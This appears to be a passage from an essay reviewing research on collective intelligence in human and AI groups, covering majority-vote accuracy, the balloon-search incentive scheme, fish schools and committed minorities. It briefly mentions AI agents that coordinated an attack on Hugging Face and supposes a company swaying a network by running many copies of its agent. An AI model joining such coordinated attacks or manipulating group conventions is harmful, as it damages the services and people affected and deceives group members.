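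They cite experiments in which small groups did many kinds of tasks, from brainstorming to moral reasoning. A single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance, so groups seem to have something like general intelligence. How members interacted mattered more than how clever each one was. Groups did better when members took roughly equal turns to speak and were good at reading one another's reactions. Varied knowledge also helped, and blindly following others usually did harm.

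The value of independent judgement is easy to calculate. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

or about 98 per cent. If they all copy one person, it is still 60 per cent. This matters for networks of AI agents, which are often copies of the same model. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against one another. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may judge little better than one.

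As an example of what groups can do, Yang and Sandberg describe a competition to find ten weather balloons somewhere in the United States. The winning team took less than nine hours. It paid people for recruiting searchers as well as for finding balloons. If the finder gets $2,000 and each recruiter gets half as much as the person they recruited, the total never exceeds $4,000 per balloon, however long the chain. Yang and Sandberg suggest that similar methods could quickly locate dangerous objects or people carrying a disease.

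Their argument doesn't depend on a global mind or a superorganism, and like Tomašev and colleagues, they cite no work on the global brain. They are right that most disasters are easier to handle if people cooperate well, but a group that is better at reaching its goals is safer only if those goals are good. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information, divided up the work and made sacrifices for one another, which would be admirable in a disaster relief team.

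Yang and Sandberg hope that differences between people can become a source of strength. Their example is a school of fish, where each fish senses a different part of the water and their movements combine the information. This works because the fish mostly want the same things, such as food and safety. Combining information helps much less when one group profits from something that endangers everyone else.

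Yang and Sandberg also describe an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the whole group's conventions. Such minorities can be useful, and they give the example of scientists who drew attention to lead pollution and damage to the ozone layer. But in a network open to AI agents, a company could create a committed minority just by running enough copies of its own agent. Yang and Sandberg wrote that researchers still knew too little about how to design groups in which people and AI work together, and that most existing studies concerned routine tasks rather than emergencies.
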